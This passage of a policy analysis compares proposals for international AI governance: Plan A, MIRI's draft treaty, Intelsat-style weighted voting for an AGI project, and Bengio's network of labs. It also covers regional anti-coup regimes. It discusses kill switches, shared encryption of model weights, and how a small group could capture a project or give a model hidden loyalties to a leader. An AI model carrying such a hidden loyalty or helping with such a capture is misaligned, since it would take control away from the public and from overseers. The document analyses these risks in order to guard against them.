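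Within a decade, the plan would grow from an agreement about chips into an agreement about the economy. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's after ten years than it was at the start, and the United States could overpower China without breaking any limit on AI. The governments would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitored. This expansion resembles Caplan's worry that an environmental treaty could turn into a government, although here two national governments would gain the new powers.

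### Who settles disagreements?

Plan A illustrates how decisions would work with a dispute in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method because a model could acquire new abilities after its safety tests. Chinese regulators think it is fine. The question goes up to the two presidents, who "bargain and threaten" and "yell at each other" until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. In general, the Consortium bans a practice if most nations consider it unsafe, with each nation's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

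The LessWrong critic objects that this is not a decision procedure. Countries sign agreements partly to settle disputes by rules instead of power, as members of the World Trade Organization do when they take a dispute to its panels. The critic doubts that a procedure could easily be added. A rule that let other countries break a tie between the United States and China would be unacceptable to whichever of them expected to lose. Without a rule, the scenario depends on powerful governments making wise choices.

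One of the plan's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may well be true for American and Chinese citizens, but people elsewhere lack the clout to influence those decisions, and MIRI's draft at least specifies in advance who would overrule them.

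The deterrent behind the bargaining is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country would put much of its AI hardware where the other could destroy it. For example, Chinese data centres might be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. A government that destroyed its rival's hardware would expect to lose its own.

The critic compares this unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are on their way, whereas a panel of quarrelling experts would have to judge whether an AI project had become dangerous. One side might also destroy the hardware for reasons unrelated to that danger. Suppose, for illustration, that both economies start at 100, and that shutting down all AI would shrink the American economy to 60 and the Chinese economy to 80. A Chinese government that cared mainly about relative strength might find that outcome worthwhile, and an American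 government that foresaw this would hesitate to sign. Friedman adds that a government could be tempted to strike first in a false alarm, because its data centres, unlike nuclear submarines, could not survive an attack and retaliate.

The deterrent has an advantage for people who fear concentrated power, because a ruler has much less use for a weapon that also disables the ruler's own AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, notes in remarks reproduced in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that the deterrent would let any of two to five actors cause a "global compute winter". Other proposals would let a few actors switch off the computing of people they disliked while exempting themselves. MIRI's draft lacks this advantage, since the United States or China could bomb a smaller country's data centres and keep its own.

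### Would Plan A spread power or concentrate it?

One exchange under the LessWrong critique concerned what the two governments would do once they had the means of control. A commenter argued that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a nearly identical plan in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer the second plan. The commenter's example was China, which would have no reason to accept Plan A with its privacy rules when it could propose Plan A without them.

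The plan's author didn't dispute that governments might switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether any other plan avoided that risk. The author said the group had tried hard to reduce the concentration of power, partly by spreading frontier AI more widely and opening its training to public view. The author also considered a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, much less bad than one global dictator, and thought openness would help those democracies survive by making it harder for a president to use AI to seize power.

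Plan A would leave more people able to resist a takeover than an unrestrained race that one company or government wins. But its provisions that protect a rival government would probably last longer than those that protect the public. Each superpower would have a strong interest in checking that the other's chips were where they should be, and could retaliate if they weren't. Neither would have much reason to retaliate if the other began reading its own citizens' messages.

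The critic also doubts that other democracies would have any say in the Consortium, because China would object to being outvoted. If they had none, the Consortium's democratic element would depend mostly on the United States remaining a democracy.

The ban on new open-weight models is a related problem, because such models let a medium-sized company run AI on its own servers and let customers choose a provider that specialises in privacy. The critic compares this to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, since a government can't treat every user as a suspect. Another participant expected companies to compete on privacy if they were all held to the same limit on ability. European governments that wanted to keep secrets from one another might also pay for reliable safeguards. The critic doubted that such services would be open to foreigners.

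The plan's author was willing to drop the ban but acknowledged that terrorists would then probably use open models to engineer a pandemic eventually, though better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, rejects Plan A entirely. In comments reproduced in the blog post *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, he grants that it is meant to limit authoritarianism but thinks its proposals violate the spirit of the US constitution's protections for speech and against searches. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, replies that Naam is comparing the plan with a world in which unrestricted AI development goes well. Buterin thinks much of the disagreement is about what unrestricted development would lead to. He would side with the plan's opponents if AI turns out to be a normal technology and would be closer to supporting it if superintelligence is likely by 2030,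 but he doesn't know which is true.

The plan's assumption that AI companies will stay private matters more to the distribution of power than any of these provisions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that the plan doesn't consider a US government takeover of the companies, although the government has the legal means and the companies are unpopular. The reader doubts that a president who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. If each government merged its companies into one national project, inspectors could continue to work as planned, but the competing developers that were supposed to disperse power would be gone.

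### Would either capital accept the bargain?

Friedman argues that the plan mistakes a shared danger for a bargain that both sides would want to keep. The plan offers China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

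Alexander expects China to prefer an enforced tie to losing the race. According to the LessWrong critique, China may not expect to lose, since the American lead in AI is perhaps eight months and China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. The plan's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but added that the United States would then have more.

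A simple calculation shows when a bargain is possible. Suppose a race either ends in disaster for both countries, with probability *q*, or gives everything to one of them. If there is no disaster, the United States thinks it would win with probability *u*, and China thinks it would win with probability *v*. If everything is worth 1, racing is worth (1 − *q*)*u* to the United States and (1 − *q*)*v* to China. A safe agreement has benefits worth 1 to divide between them, so it can satisfy both only if

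(1 − *q*)(*u* + *v*) < 1.

If the United States and China agree about the odds, their estimates of their own chances of winning, *u* and *v*, add up to 1, and any shared danger leaves room for a deal. If the United States instead puts its chance at 80% and China puts its own at 50%, each wants more than the other will give up, unless both believe that the chance of disaster is above 23%.

The AI Futures Project expects political leaders to become much more worried as AI advances, which would raise *q*. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. He thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect. The calculation omits that preference. It also assumes that each side will receive its promised share. But Friedman's deeper objection is that inspectors can detect cheating but can't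 give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once its relative power has changed.

The plan would be no easier to carry out in the United States. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Friedman complains that the plan assumes the United States can command industry as China does, and that China will be as open to auditors as the United States is. The divided institutions that make the agreement hard to implement also restrain the president, and a president who could override them to carry out Plan A could do so for other purposes.

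According to Friedman, the people who wrote the plan gave individual estimates of its chance of happening that ranged from 3% to 15%. He would start with narrower steps, such as limited inspections of civilian data centres, shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities, and concessions that each side could reverse. Outside arbitrators would settle disputes. These steps would give nobody much new power, but they would also do little to stop anyone determined to race ahead.

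### Who gains from the exit terms?

A limit on AI can outlast the danger that justified it, or end before anyone has dealt with that danger. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none defines the point at which its purpose is achieved and the whole treaty ends. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

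MIRI's draft has no end date, and the council would have to agree before relaxing the limits, so either the United States or China could keep them in force by refusing. This would give the country that benefits from deadlock an advantage in any later negotiation. A government that had fallen behind could demand chips or political concessions in return for its consent, and other countries would have to wait while the two bargained.

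Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the signatories couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An extension would also need their agreement, so deadlock would favour whoever wanted to resume development. That would probably be the country with the best models and the most chips, because it would have the least to fear from a new race. Finke also suggests that a chosen group of signatories might decide for everyone, which would prevent deadlock but give the group's members the same kind of privilege as MIRI's council.

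The conditions for lifting a treaty's limits can give power to anyone able to stop them from being met. MIRI suggests that one condition for lifting its ban might be a globally monitored project to develop AI. Finke warns that if such a condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the agreement in force by staying out. If the condition were a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident deliberately. Buterin's idea of agreeing in advance on events that would start a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%, has a similar weakness, since people could try to manipulate those events. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because the industry has already rushed past several supposed red lines.

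A right to leave also benefits some states more than others. Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. If the United States left, it would keep its laboratories and chips and could start training almost immediately. A country that had neither would be free to build them but couldn't afford to.

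Under MIRI's proposal, a country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still be open to attack if it tried to develop superintelligence. These terms would make it very hard for a smaller country to leave. The same terms would apply to the United States and China, but nobody could seize their chips without risking a major war.

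Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to keep its two main parties from leaving. Unlike any earlier treaty, it would end by giving AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of force. Astral Codex Ten explains that the governments would do this in about 2040, once they were very certain that the systems were safe. Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but the AI would refuse to help any of them carry out a coup.

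AIs that refused to help with a coup could be the strongest protection against a human power grab in any of these proposals, since they would restore the check that soldiers and officials provide now when they refuse to take part. They could also make the existing distribution of power permanent. Somebody would have to define a coup, and an AI that protected every established government would defend dictatorships against their own people as well as defending democracies. Alexander expects each country to choose its AI's values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The governments in office in the late 2030s would therefore have enormous influence over an arrangement that later generations might be unable to change.

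### The three designs compared

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what developers may do? | The United States and China, each with a veto | A network of national safety institutes | The United States and China, by bargaining over a shared ceiling |
| Who inspects? | A technical agency, with American and Chinese inspectors | Auditors under the institutes' oversight | Each government inspects the other's data centres |
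| What happens to a dangerous project? | Sanctions, loss of hardware or, as a last resort, military attack | The institutes pause it | Negotiation, backed by the threat to destroy AI hardware on both sides |
| What say do other states have? | They can make suggestions but have no vote | They can take part through their own institutes | They are observers who receive a share of the benefits |
| How do states leave, or the limits end? | A state gives 12 months' notice and loses its large chip clusters; the limits end when the council agrees | A pause ends when the institutes accept the risk | Deterrence discourages leaving; AI systems receive final control over the use of force in about 2040 |

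## Who would hold power if countries built advanced AI together?

A joint project, in which several states build the most advanced AI together, could end the race among them and let them decide together to slow down. They would usually also agree to stop anyone else on their territory from competing. But the most powerful AI would then be in one place, and a small group that captured it might have no rival of equal power. People who want an international agreement in order to prevent a power grab will therefore find a joint project the hardest kind to defend. The Baruch Plan would have taken a similar risk with atomic energy.

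### A partnership led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and private companies. The allies might include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay for an American-led project and the United States gets the first and fullest access to the results. The partnership would exclude China because Belfield thinks admitting an adversary would make theft too likely.

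The allies would probably have no votes. Belfield considers requiring consensus, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes partly by money, as the International Monetary Fund does. Each option could lead to deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States. Belfield therefore expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies. They could bargain over the terms before joining, object later, and leave if they were unhappy.

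The project's computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Manufacturers would sell their newest AI chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. After training a model, the project could pass the chips on to licensed companies or agencies in the member countries. Governments wouldn't have to ban private frontier projects, because companies outside the partnership couldn't get the chips in time to compete. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and that Congress and the courts would need to watch the project closely.

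Belfield still ranks an allied project as less prone to misuse than private companies, and a purely national project as the most prone. Allies and investors would want to know what they were paying for, so the project's leaders would have to share evidence and explain their plans. By contrast, the US government kept the Manhattan Project's funding secret from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president.

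The right to leave would protect allies most at the beginning, when the project needed their money and researchers. An ally that left after the project had built a decisive system would probably have to go without it. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Allies that control part of the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, would keep their influence longer, but only while the project needed new chips that it couldn't make without them.

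### Intelsat's weighted votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) looks for a way to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would give US allies a formal say and still be acceptable to the US government. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran a global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964.

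The United States could have built the network alone. It had a large technical lead, and the American company that would manage the system had already ordered the first satellite. But the government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a shared network would be better for that than an American one. It also wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that mainly served rich countries.

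Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members were deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so with their help the United States could overrule all of Europe. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

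Intelsat owned the satellites, and members could own the ground stations in their own countries. For the first several years, the United States had a majority of the votes, and COMSAT, a private US company created by Congress, managed the system. The US president appointed three of COMSAT's 15 directors.

That dominance didn't last. The founders had promised in 1964 to negotiate permanent terms later, and the resulting agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and gave COMSAT until 1979 to hand over management. This is one of the more encouraging precedents for a joint AI project because the strongest member agreed to give up its majority.

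The United States accepted this partly because, according to Forethought, everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and it cared most about early choices, such as which kind of satellite to use. If its lead in AI grew instead, it would have less reason to give up control. Losing a dispute inside Intelsat was also bearable, because armed forces had their own satellites and members could still make telephone calls by cable. A country that lost control over the only superintelligence might have no alternative.

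### A worked example of weighted voting

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a detailed plan, "Intelsat for AGI". The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. The organisation would own the models and pay one or more companies to develop them, and members would need its permission for any very large training run of their own. Forethought openly says that the United States would gain a monopoly on AGI that it largely controls.

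The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan would reserve another 10% for all countries that follow the rules and sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies. Countries would have votes in proportion to their shares, but companies would have none. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which company develops the AI, what limits to set on its values and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

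Suppose first that countries hold all the shares, so that there are 100 votes. An ordinary proposal needs more than 50. The United States has 52, so it can pass one even if the other members cast all 48 of their votes against it.

A major proposal needs at least 66.7 votes, so any group with more than 33.3 can block it. The United States can do this alone. The other members can block the United States only if they vote together, because it needs just 14.7 of their 48 votes to win. The eight other founders have 15 votes in total, barely enough for the United States to win with their support. In general, if a proposal needs a share *q* of the votes, a group with more than 1 − *q* can block it, and a member with *q* or more can pass it alone.

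If companies buy some of the shares on sale, those shares carry no votes, so the total number of votes falls while the United States keeps its 52.

| Shares that companies buy | Votes that remain | American share of the votes | Votes the US needs from others for a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| 10 | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| 20 | 80 | 65.0% | 1.3 |
| 23 | 77 | 67.5% | 0 |

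If companies bought all 23%, the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes without buying any more shares. This assumes that the reserved 10% carries votes, which the plan doesn't make clear. If those shares carried no votes, the United States would reach two thirds once companies had bought 12%. The result also assumes that the two-thirds threshold counts only voting shares. If it counted all shares, including the companies', private investment would make major decisions harder to pass. With companies holding 23%, opponents with little more than 10% could block any major decision.

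Under the separate rule about founders, the United States could not decide major questions alone, because it would still need five others to agree. But the draft treaty in the plan's appendix omits that rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. A negotiator for a smaller country would want to restore the rule.

The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. It includes amendments to the treaty and limits on the AI's values meant to keep the AI from being loyal to one country or person. It doesn't mention who may use a new model inside the project before its release, or who chooses the security staff. Unless the members interpreted the list broadly, the United States could settle these questions with its 52%. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access, two of the main routes to a power grab, depend on such decisions.

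Forethought intends these terms to be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. They might therefore have to negotiate when the United States already controlled the finished system and the allies' earlier contributions no longer gave them much leverage.

### Stopping the strongest member from taking over

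Voting rules work only while the strongest member obeys them. To discourage the United States from seizing the project, Intelsat for AGI would put half of its computing power in other founding countries and give every founding country's leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt each model's parameters and give every founding country one part of them. Nobody could decrypt a model unless six of the nine founding countries agreed.

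These protections would make a sudden seizure much harder, but they have gaps. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so whoever controlled the machines might copy it then, unless the hardware prevented this. A founder could also hesitate to use a kill switch if its own hospitals and banks relied on the project's AI. And the switch wouldn't help against misuse that its holders didn't notice.

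Another design relies more on the members' power to stop the project than on their power to direct it. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few secure sites, supervise all advanced AI development there and control access to the results. It would have a strong executive so it could act fast, and a parliament that could dismiss the executive. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computers without the organisation's consent. As a last resort, states with suitable weapons could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities to limit deaths.

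With ten members and one vote each, any three could halt the project. Somebody who wanted to misuse it openly would need at least eight members to go along, compared with one for an ordinary decision in Intelsat for AGI. This protects well against a dominant member, but it also lets any three governments extract concessions by threatening to turn off everyone's AI. Requiring more votes to halt the project would make such threats rarer, but it would also make it easier for a large country and its allies to protect an abuse.

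The organisation itself could still be a danger. It would be allowed to use its most advanced AI only for a few purposes, such as safety research and defence, but it would have better AI than any of the governments supervising it. If a few officials took control of it, they might disable the switches before the members realised. It would also monitor everything other people did with advanced AI, which would give it the kind of access that critics of Plan A feared. The members could still bomb the sites if the switches failed, but that wouldn't help if the officials had already copied the models elsewhere.

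### A network of public laboratories

Several laboratories might offer better protection than one. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. Their only mission would be to build safe AI that could defend humanity against AI systems nobody controls. They would share their progress with one another, and their rules would forbid them to use AI to gain military or economic dominance.

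An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set common safety rules. It might also pool computing resources and some of the funding. Bengio doesn't propose a voting rule for it, or say who would own the pooled chips or where they would be. Protection against capture comes mainly from having several laboratories of similar strength. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of an AI system, the others could respond with AI at least as capable.

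Suppose each laboratory has a 10% chance of being captured by a small group, independently of the others. If there is only one laboratory, that is also the chance that a small group controls all the most advanced AI. With a network of four, the chance that at least one is captured rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, while the chance that all four are captured falls to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The network is therefore much safer than a single laboratory if the remaining laboratories can contain a captured one, but considerably more dangerous if one captured laboratory can overpower the rest or release something they can't stop, such as an engineered virus.

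The chances wouldn't really be independent. Laboratories that shared their methods might also share a hidden flaw, and a political movement could take power in several democracies at once. The umbrella organisation might also become a single point of failure. If all the laboratories trained their models on one pool of chips, whoever controlled the pool could cut off any laboratory's access.

Bengio wants the laboratories to keep much of their work secret so that criminals or hostile AI systems couldn't plan around the defences. Journalists and most academics would then see little, so the laboratories would be the main check on one another. Governments might also demand military or political advantages in return for their money. Bengio proposes that the democracies negotiate the funding together and agree to rule out using AI for such advantages, which seems more promising than leaving each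 laboratory to resist its own government.

### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is mainly about whether the US government should merge the West's frontier AI projects, but most of its arguments also apply to an international project.

Rival companies currently have the expertise to recognise wrongdoing at a competitor and a reason to expose it. Merging them into a single project would remove this check. The people running the project could more easily give its AI a hidden loyalty, because fewer outsiders would know how to find one. They could also keep the best systems to themselves for longer, because they wouldn't risk losing customers to a rival.

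A single project would probably also be closer to the government. A president has limited time and can give much more attention to one project than to each of five. The project would gain access to the state's other resources, and fewer independent centres of power could object to what the project or the government did.

One argument for a single project is security, since it would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection against spies. It would also remove the race among Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety or have too little time to notice signs of a coup. Forethought thinks both advantages may be smaller than they look. A single project would be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. Governments could also require several companies to meet high security standards, and regulate the race between them.

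A joint Western project could either widen or narrow the West's lead over China. Combining the West's chips might widen it, which would allow a longer pause when AI became dangerous. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might merge its own projects in response. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop.

The other main argument in favour is that a government could oversee one project under stronger rules than private companies would adopt for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should create such a project but sets out what it would need. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or refuse important steps, such as training a new model. Internal auditors would examine how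 the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could object to decisions through a representative who kept their names secret. The project would also prepare a plan for responding to an attempted power grab by its own people.

Most companies today have nothing this thorough. But the board would depend on the project's leaders to obey it, and on Congress to react if they didn't. Forethought pointed out that checks like these are a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to respond to them to survive. Letting many firms adapt the project's models and sell access to them would be a good way to spread its benefits, but that would also be a matter of policy. A project with enough power could abandon any of these rules, and Forethought had seen no design robust enough to prevent this. Its best guess, which it described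 as very uncertain, was that a single Western project would do more harm than good.

In 2026 Forethought took a more favourable view of an international project, tentatively calling it the most desirable feasible option. The two conclusions are compatible because they depend on what would happen without such a project. If several well-regulated companies would keep competing, merging them would remove a protection against concentrated power. If the US government would take over frontier AI anyway, an international project looks safer, because other governments would have some say in it, whereas one president would control a US project.

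### Who could resist the project from outside?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive advantage. Whoever had the final say over its AI's instructions could then decide what happened to everyone else, including whether other countries regained any power.

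A private company would be the least likely to take over, because it has a government above it. A national project has no government above it, but foreign states could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips. A project run by several governments would be even harder for outsiders to stop, because it would have more military strength, it might include the whole chip supply chain, and many of the countries that could have opposed it would be members.

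Adding members therefore makes it harder for one leader to take over the project but also harder for the rest of the world to resist it. Forethought thinks the first effect matters more, since the other governments could oppose a member that became authoritarian. Forethought would limit membership to democracies and give each a fixed share of the votes, because if votes depended on population, a country with AGI might win control by creating millions of digital citizens.

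This reasoning is convincing only if the other members can act on their opposition. Eight allies would restrain an American president who tried to seize the project if they could block major decisions and shut down the data centres. In Belfield's partnership, however, the president only has to consult them, so they would have to rely on persuasion and the threat to leave.

Countries outside the project would have even less protection. Under Intelsat for AGI, those that followed the rules would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the members would decide which outsiders were following the rules and whether to enforce the promise. A country they judged to be breaking the rules would lose its benefits and all AI-related trade.

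Finke warns that even a global project, open to every signatory of a limiting agreement, could become powerful compared with any one of them. For that reason, few governments would want to create it. If a treaty banned frontier AI until such a project existed, the ban might last much longer than the signatories expected.

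## Can a treaty between states stop a power grab inside one of them?

A treaty binds governments to one another, so a president who agrees to cap training runs makes no commitment about parliament, the courts or the next election. But heads of government account for most of the estimated risk of a human power grab, and they would also be in charge of carrying out the treaty at home. An agreement might help indirectly by reducing the haste and secrecy of an AI race, but it would do little to stop a ruler who wanted to stay in office and already had AI powerful enough to make that possible.

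### How a treaty could strengthen a ruler

To comply with an agreement limiting AI, each government would have to know who owned AI chips, license large data centres and be able to close them. The executive would normally hold these powers. A head of government could use them to deny chips to an uncooperative company, or to favour one that made its models secretly loyal to the leader, and could tell critics that the treaty required it. The agreement would probably increase government power more in the United States than in China, where the government already has much more control over companies.

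In the United States, a treaty can expand the federal government's legal powers. Lower courts struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds, but Congress passed a new one after a 1916 treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada. The Supreme Court upheld the second law in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). An AI treaty might support federal controls in the same way, although Congress can already regulate most of the AI industry as interstate commerce.

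A treaty could also weaken a check on rulers by making them safer from one another. On Fang's reading of Kant, foreign competition makes rulers leave their subjects some freedom. A treaty that guaranteed every signatory equally good AI would weaken that competition.

Some rulers have made treaties to protect themselves. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Troppau to act against revolutions in other states, and the next year Austrian troops overthrew the constitutional government in Naples. In September 2023 the military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger signed a defence pact that treats an attack on one as an attack on all and covers armed rebellion as well as invasion. Governments that shared AI for policing or surveillance could help each other stay in power without sending troops.

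### Regional rules against coups

Other agreements try to protect democracy inside their member states. *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat* (Wobig, 2013) counts eight regional organisations with democracy clauses, which require every member to be a democracy and let the others suspend one that isn't. Leaders of fragile democracies have a reason to accept such a clause, because they want outside help against their own generals.

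In the Americas, the main rule is the Inter-American Democratic Charter, which the Organization of American States (OAS) adopted in 2001. In June 2009, Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The OAS suspended Honduras, no country recognised the new government, and sanctions may have cost as much as $2 billion. The new government still held out until elections in November without restoring Zelaya to office, and most other countries eventually recognised the winner.

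The leaders of the Honduran coup claimed it was legal. Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya had supposedly written three days earlier, and his successor called the change "an absolutely legal transition". Outsiders who enforce a democracy clause therefore have to decide whose reading of a country's constitution is right. This is harder when an elected leader removes checks one at a time. The charter covers that kind of erosion too, but the leader can take the country out of the OAS. Nicaragua's government jailed the president's main rivals before the 2021 election, the OAS condemned the vote, and Nicaragua withdrew from the organisation in 2023.

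African governments began writing similar rules after a coup in Sierra Leone in 1997, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Unconstitutional Changes of Government* (2016). In the Lomé Declaration of July 2000, they condemned coups and agreed to suspend governments that came to power through them. The declaration also covers rulers who lose an election and refuse to leave office. A later charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections meant to restore democracy. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has had its own protocol on democracy since 2001.

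The table shows what happened in several countries where regional organisations acted on such rules.

| Case | Regional response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras, 2009 | Suspension and economic sanctions | New elections, but the ousted president did not return to office |
| The Gambia, 2016–17 | ECOWAS troops entered after the president refused to accept defeat | He went into exile and the winner took office |
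| Mali, 2020 and 2021 | Suspension, then closed borders and a halt to financial transactions | The junta stayed in power and left ECOWAS |
| Guinea, 2021 | Suspension and sanctions | The coup leader won the presidency in 2025 |
| Niger, 2023 | Heavy sanctions and a threat of invasion | The junta stayed in power and left ECOWAS |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2025 | Suspension and a threat of targeted sanctions | The junta postponed elections until November 2028 |
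| Benin, 2025 | Troops from ECOWAS and neighbouring countries intervened | The coup failed |

ECOWAS pushed hardest in Niger, where it told the soldiers to reinstate President Mohamed Bazoum or face possible military action. But the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso promised to defend the soldiers, and ECOWAS's deadline passed without an invasion. IPS Journal's *Not every crisis needs a gun* notes that the sanctions hurt the economy of a country of more than 25 million people, and that ECOWAS's sanctions, threats and suspensions have never restored an ousted government.

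In January 2024 all three military governments announced that they were leaving the bloc. Its rules required a year's notice (Ahram Online, *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger officially leave West Africa bloc*), so the departures took effect on 29 January 2025. Human Rights Watch warned that victims of serious abuses in the three countries might find it harder to get justice (JURIST, *Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger leave ECOWAS, sparking justice concerns*). The attempt to enforce democracy left their citizens with less outside protection than before.

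Mamady Doumbouya, who led Guinea's 2021 coup, eventually won acceptance. He overthrew the country's first freely elected president, banned protests, and won the presidency in December 2025 with 86.7% of the vote after opponents had gone to prison or into exile. AFP's *African Union says lifting sanctions against Guinea* (2026) reports that the African Union lifted Guinea's suspension and congratulated him. By July he was telling other presidents at an ECOWAS summit that sanctions were not the solution to military rule, according to Kossonou's *Mamadi Doumbouya estime que «les sanctions ne sont pas la solution»* (2026).

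President Umaro Sissoco Embaló may have organised the coup that removed him in Guinea-Bissau. Soldiers stopped the release of results three days after the November 2025 election, in which he and Fernando Dias both claimed victory. Dias accused Embaló of arranging the takeover to avoid defeat, which Embaló denied. *ECOWAS suspends Guinea-Bissau after coup* (Ulebor, 2025) reports that ECOWAS demanded Embaló's release. If Dias was right, ECOWAS was treating the coup's organiser as its main victim. The junta later won a referendum that expanded presidential powers and, on the coup's first anniversary, postponed new elections for about two years, according to the Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* reports that ECOWAS expressed "deep concern" and the African Union asked the junta to reconsider.

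Regional bodies did best where they used force quickly. ECOWAS's standby force joined troops from Nigeria, Ghana and other countries to help defeat the coup attempt in Benin, according to *ECOWAS cracks down on coups, warns Jammeh, reorders regional power structure* (Agbakwuru, 2025). The Gambia is an even more relevant case because the sitting president, Yahya Jammeh, was the one trying to keep power. But The Gambia is the smallest country on the African mainland and Senegal surrounds it on land, whereas no coalition could send troops into the United States or China to enforce an election result.

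### Do the penalties deter coups?

A count of the governments that sanctions restored leaves out any coups that the prospect of sanctions deterred. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014) uses new data on coups and elections to compare the periods before and after 1991. The vast majority of successful coups in the earlier period installed lasting rulers, while most in the later period were followed by competitive elections. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold elections.

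They attribute the change to the end of the Cold War. Western governments began withholding aid from coup leaders who didn't hold elections soon, and the Soviet Union no longer existed to replace it. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans, 2014) explains why this should also prevent some coups. Suppose political positions run from 0 to 100, with the ruler at 20 and the median voter, the person in the middle of the electorate, at 50. If outsiders can enforce elections, a successful coup will move policy to about 50. Only officers above 35 would gain from that, because their views are closer to 50 than to 20. Officers at 25 would lose, and so would extremists at 10. As this reasoning predicts, the number of coups fell after 1992.

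Successful coups also became less frequent in Africa. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counted 88 between 1952 and 2012, with 63 before 1990, 15 from then until the Lomé Declaration, and 10 afterwards. That is about 1.7 a year in the first period, 1.4 in the second, and 0.8 in the third. The counts are small, so the last fall could be due to chance. If the underlying rate had stayed the same from 1990 to 2012, there would still have been about an 11% chance of 10 or fewer of the period's 25 coups coming after the declaration.

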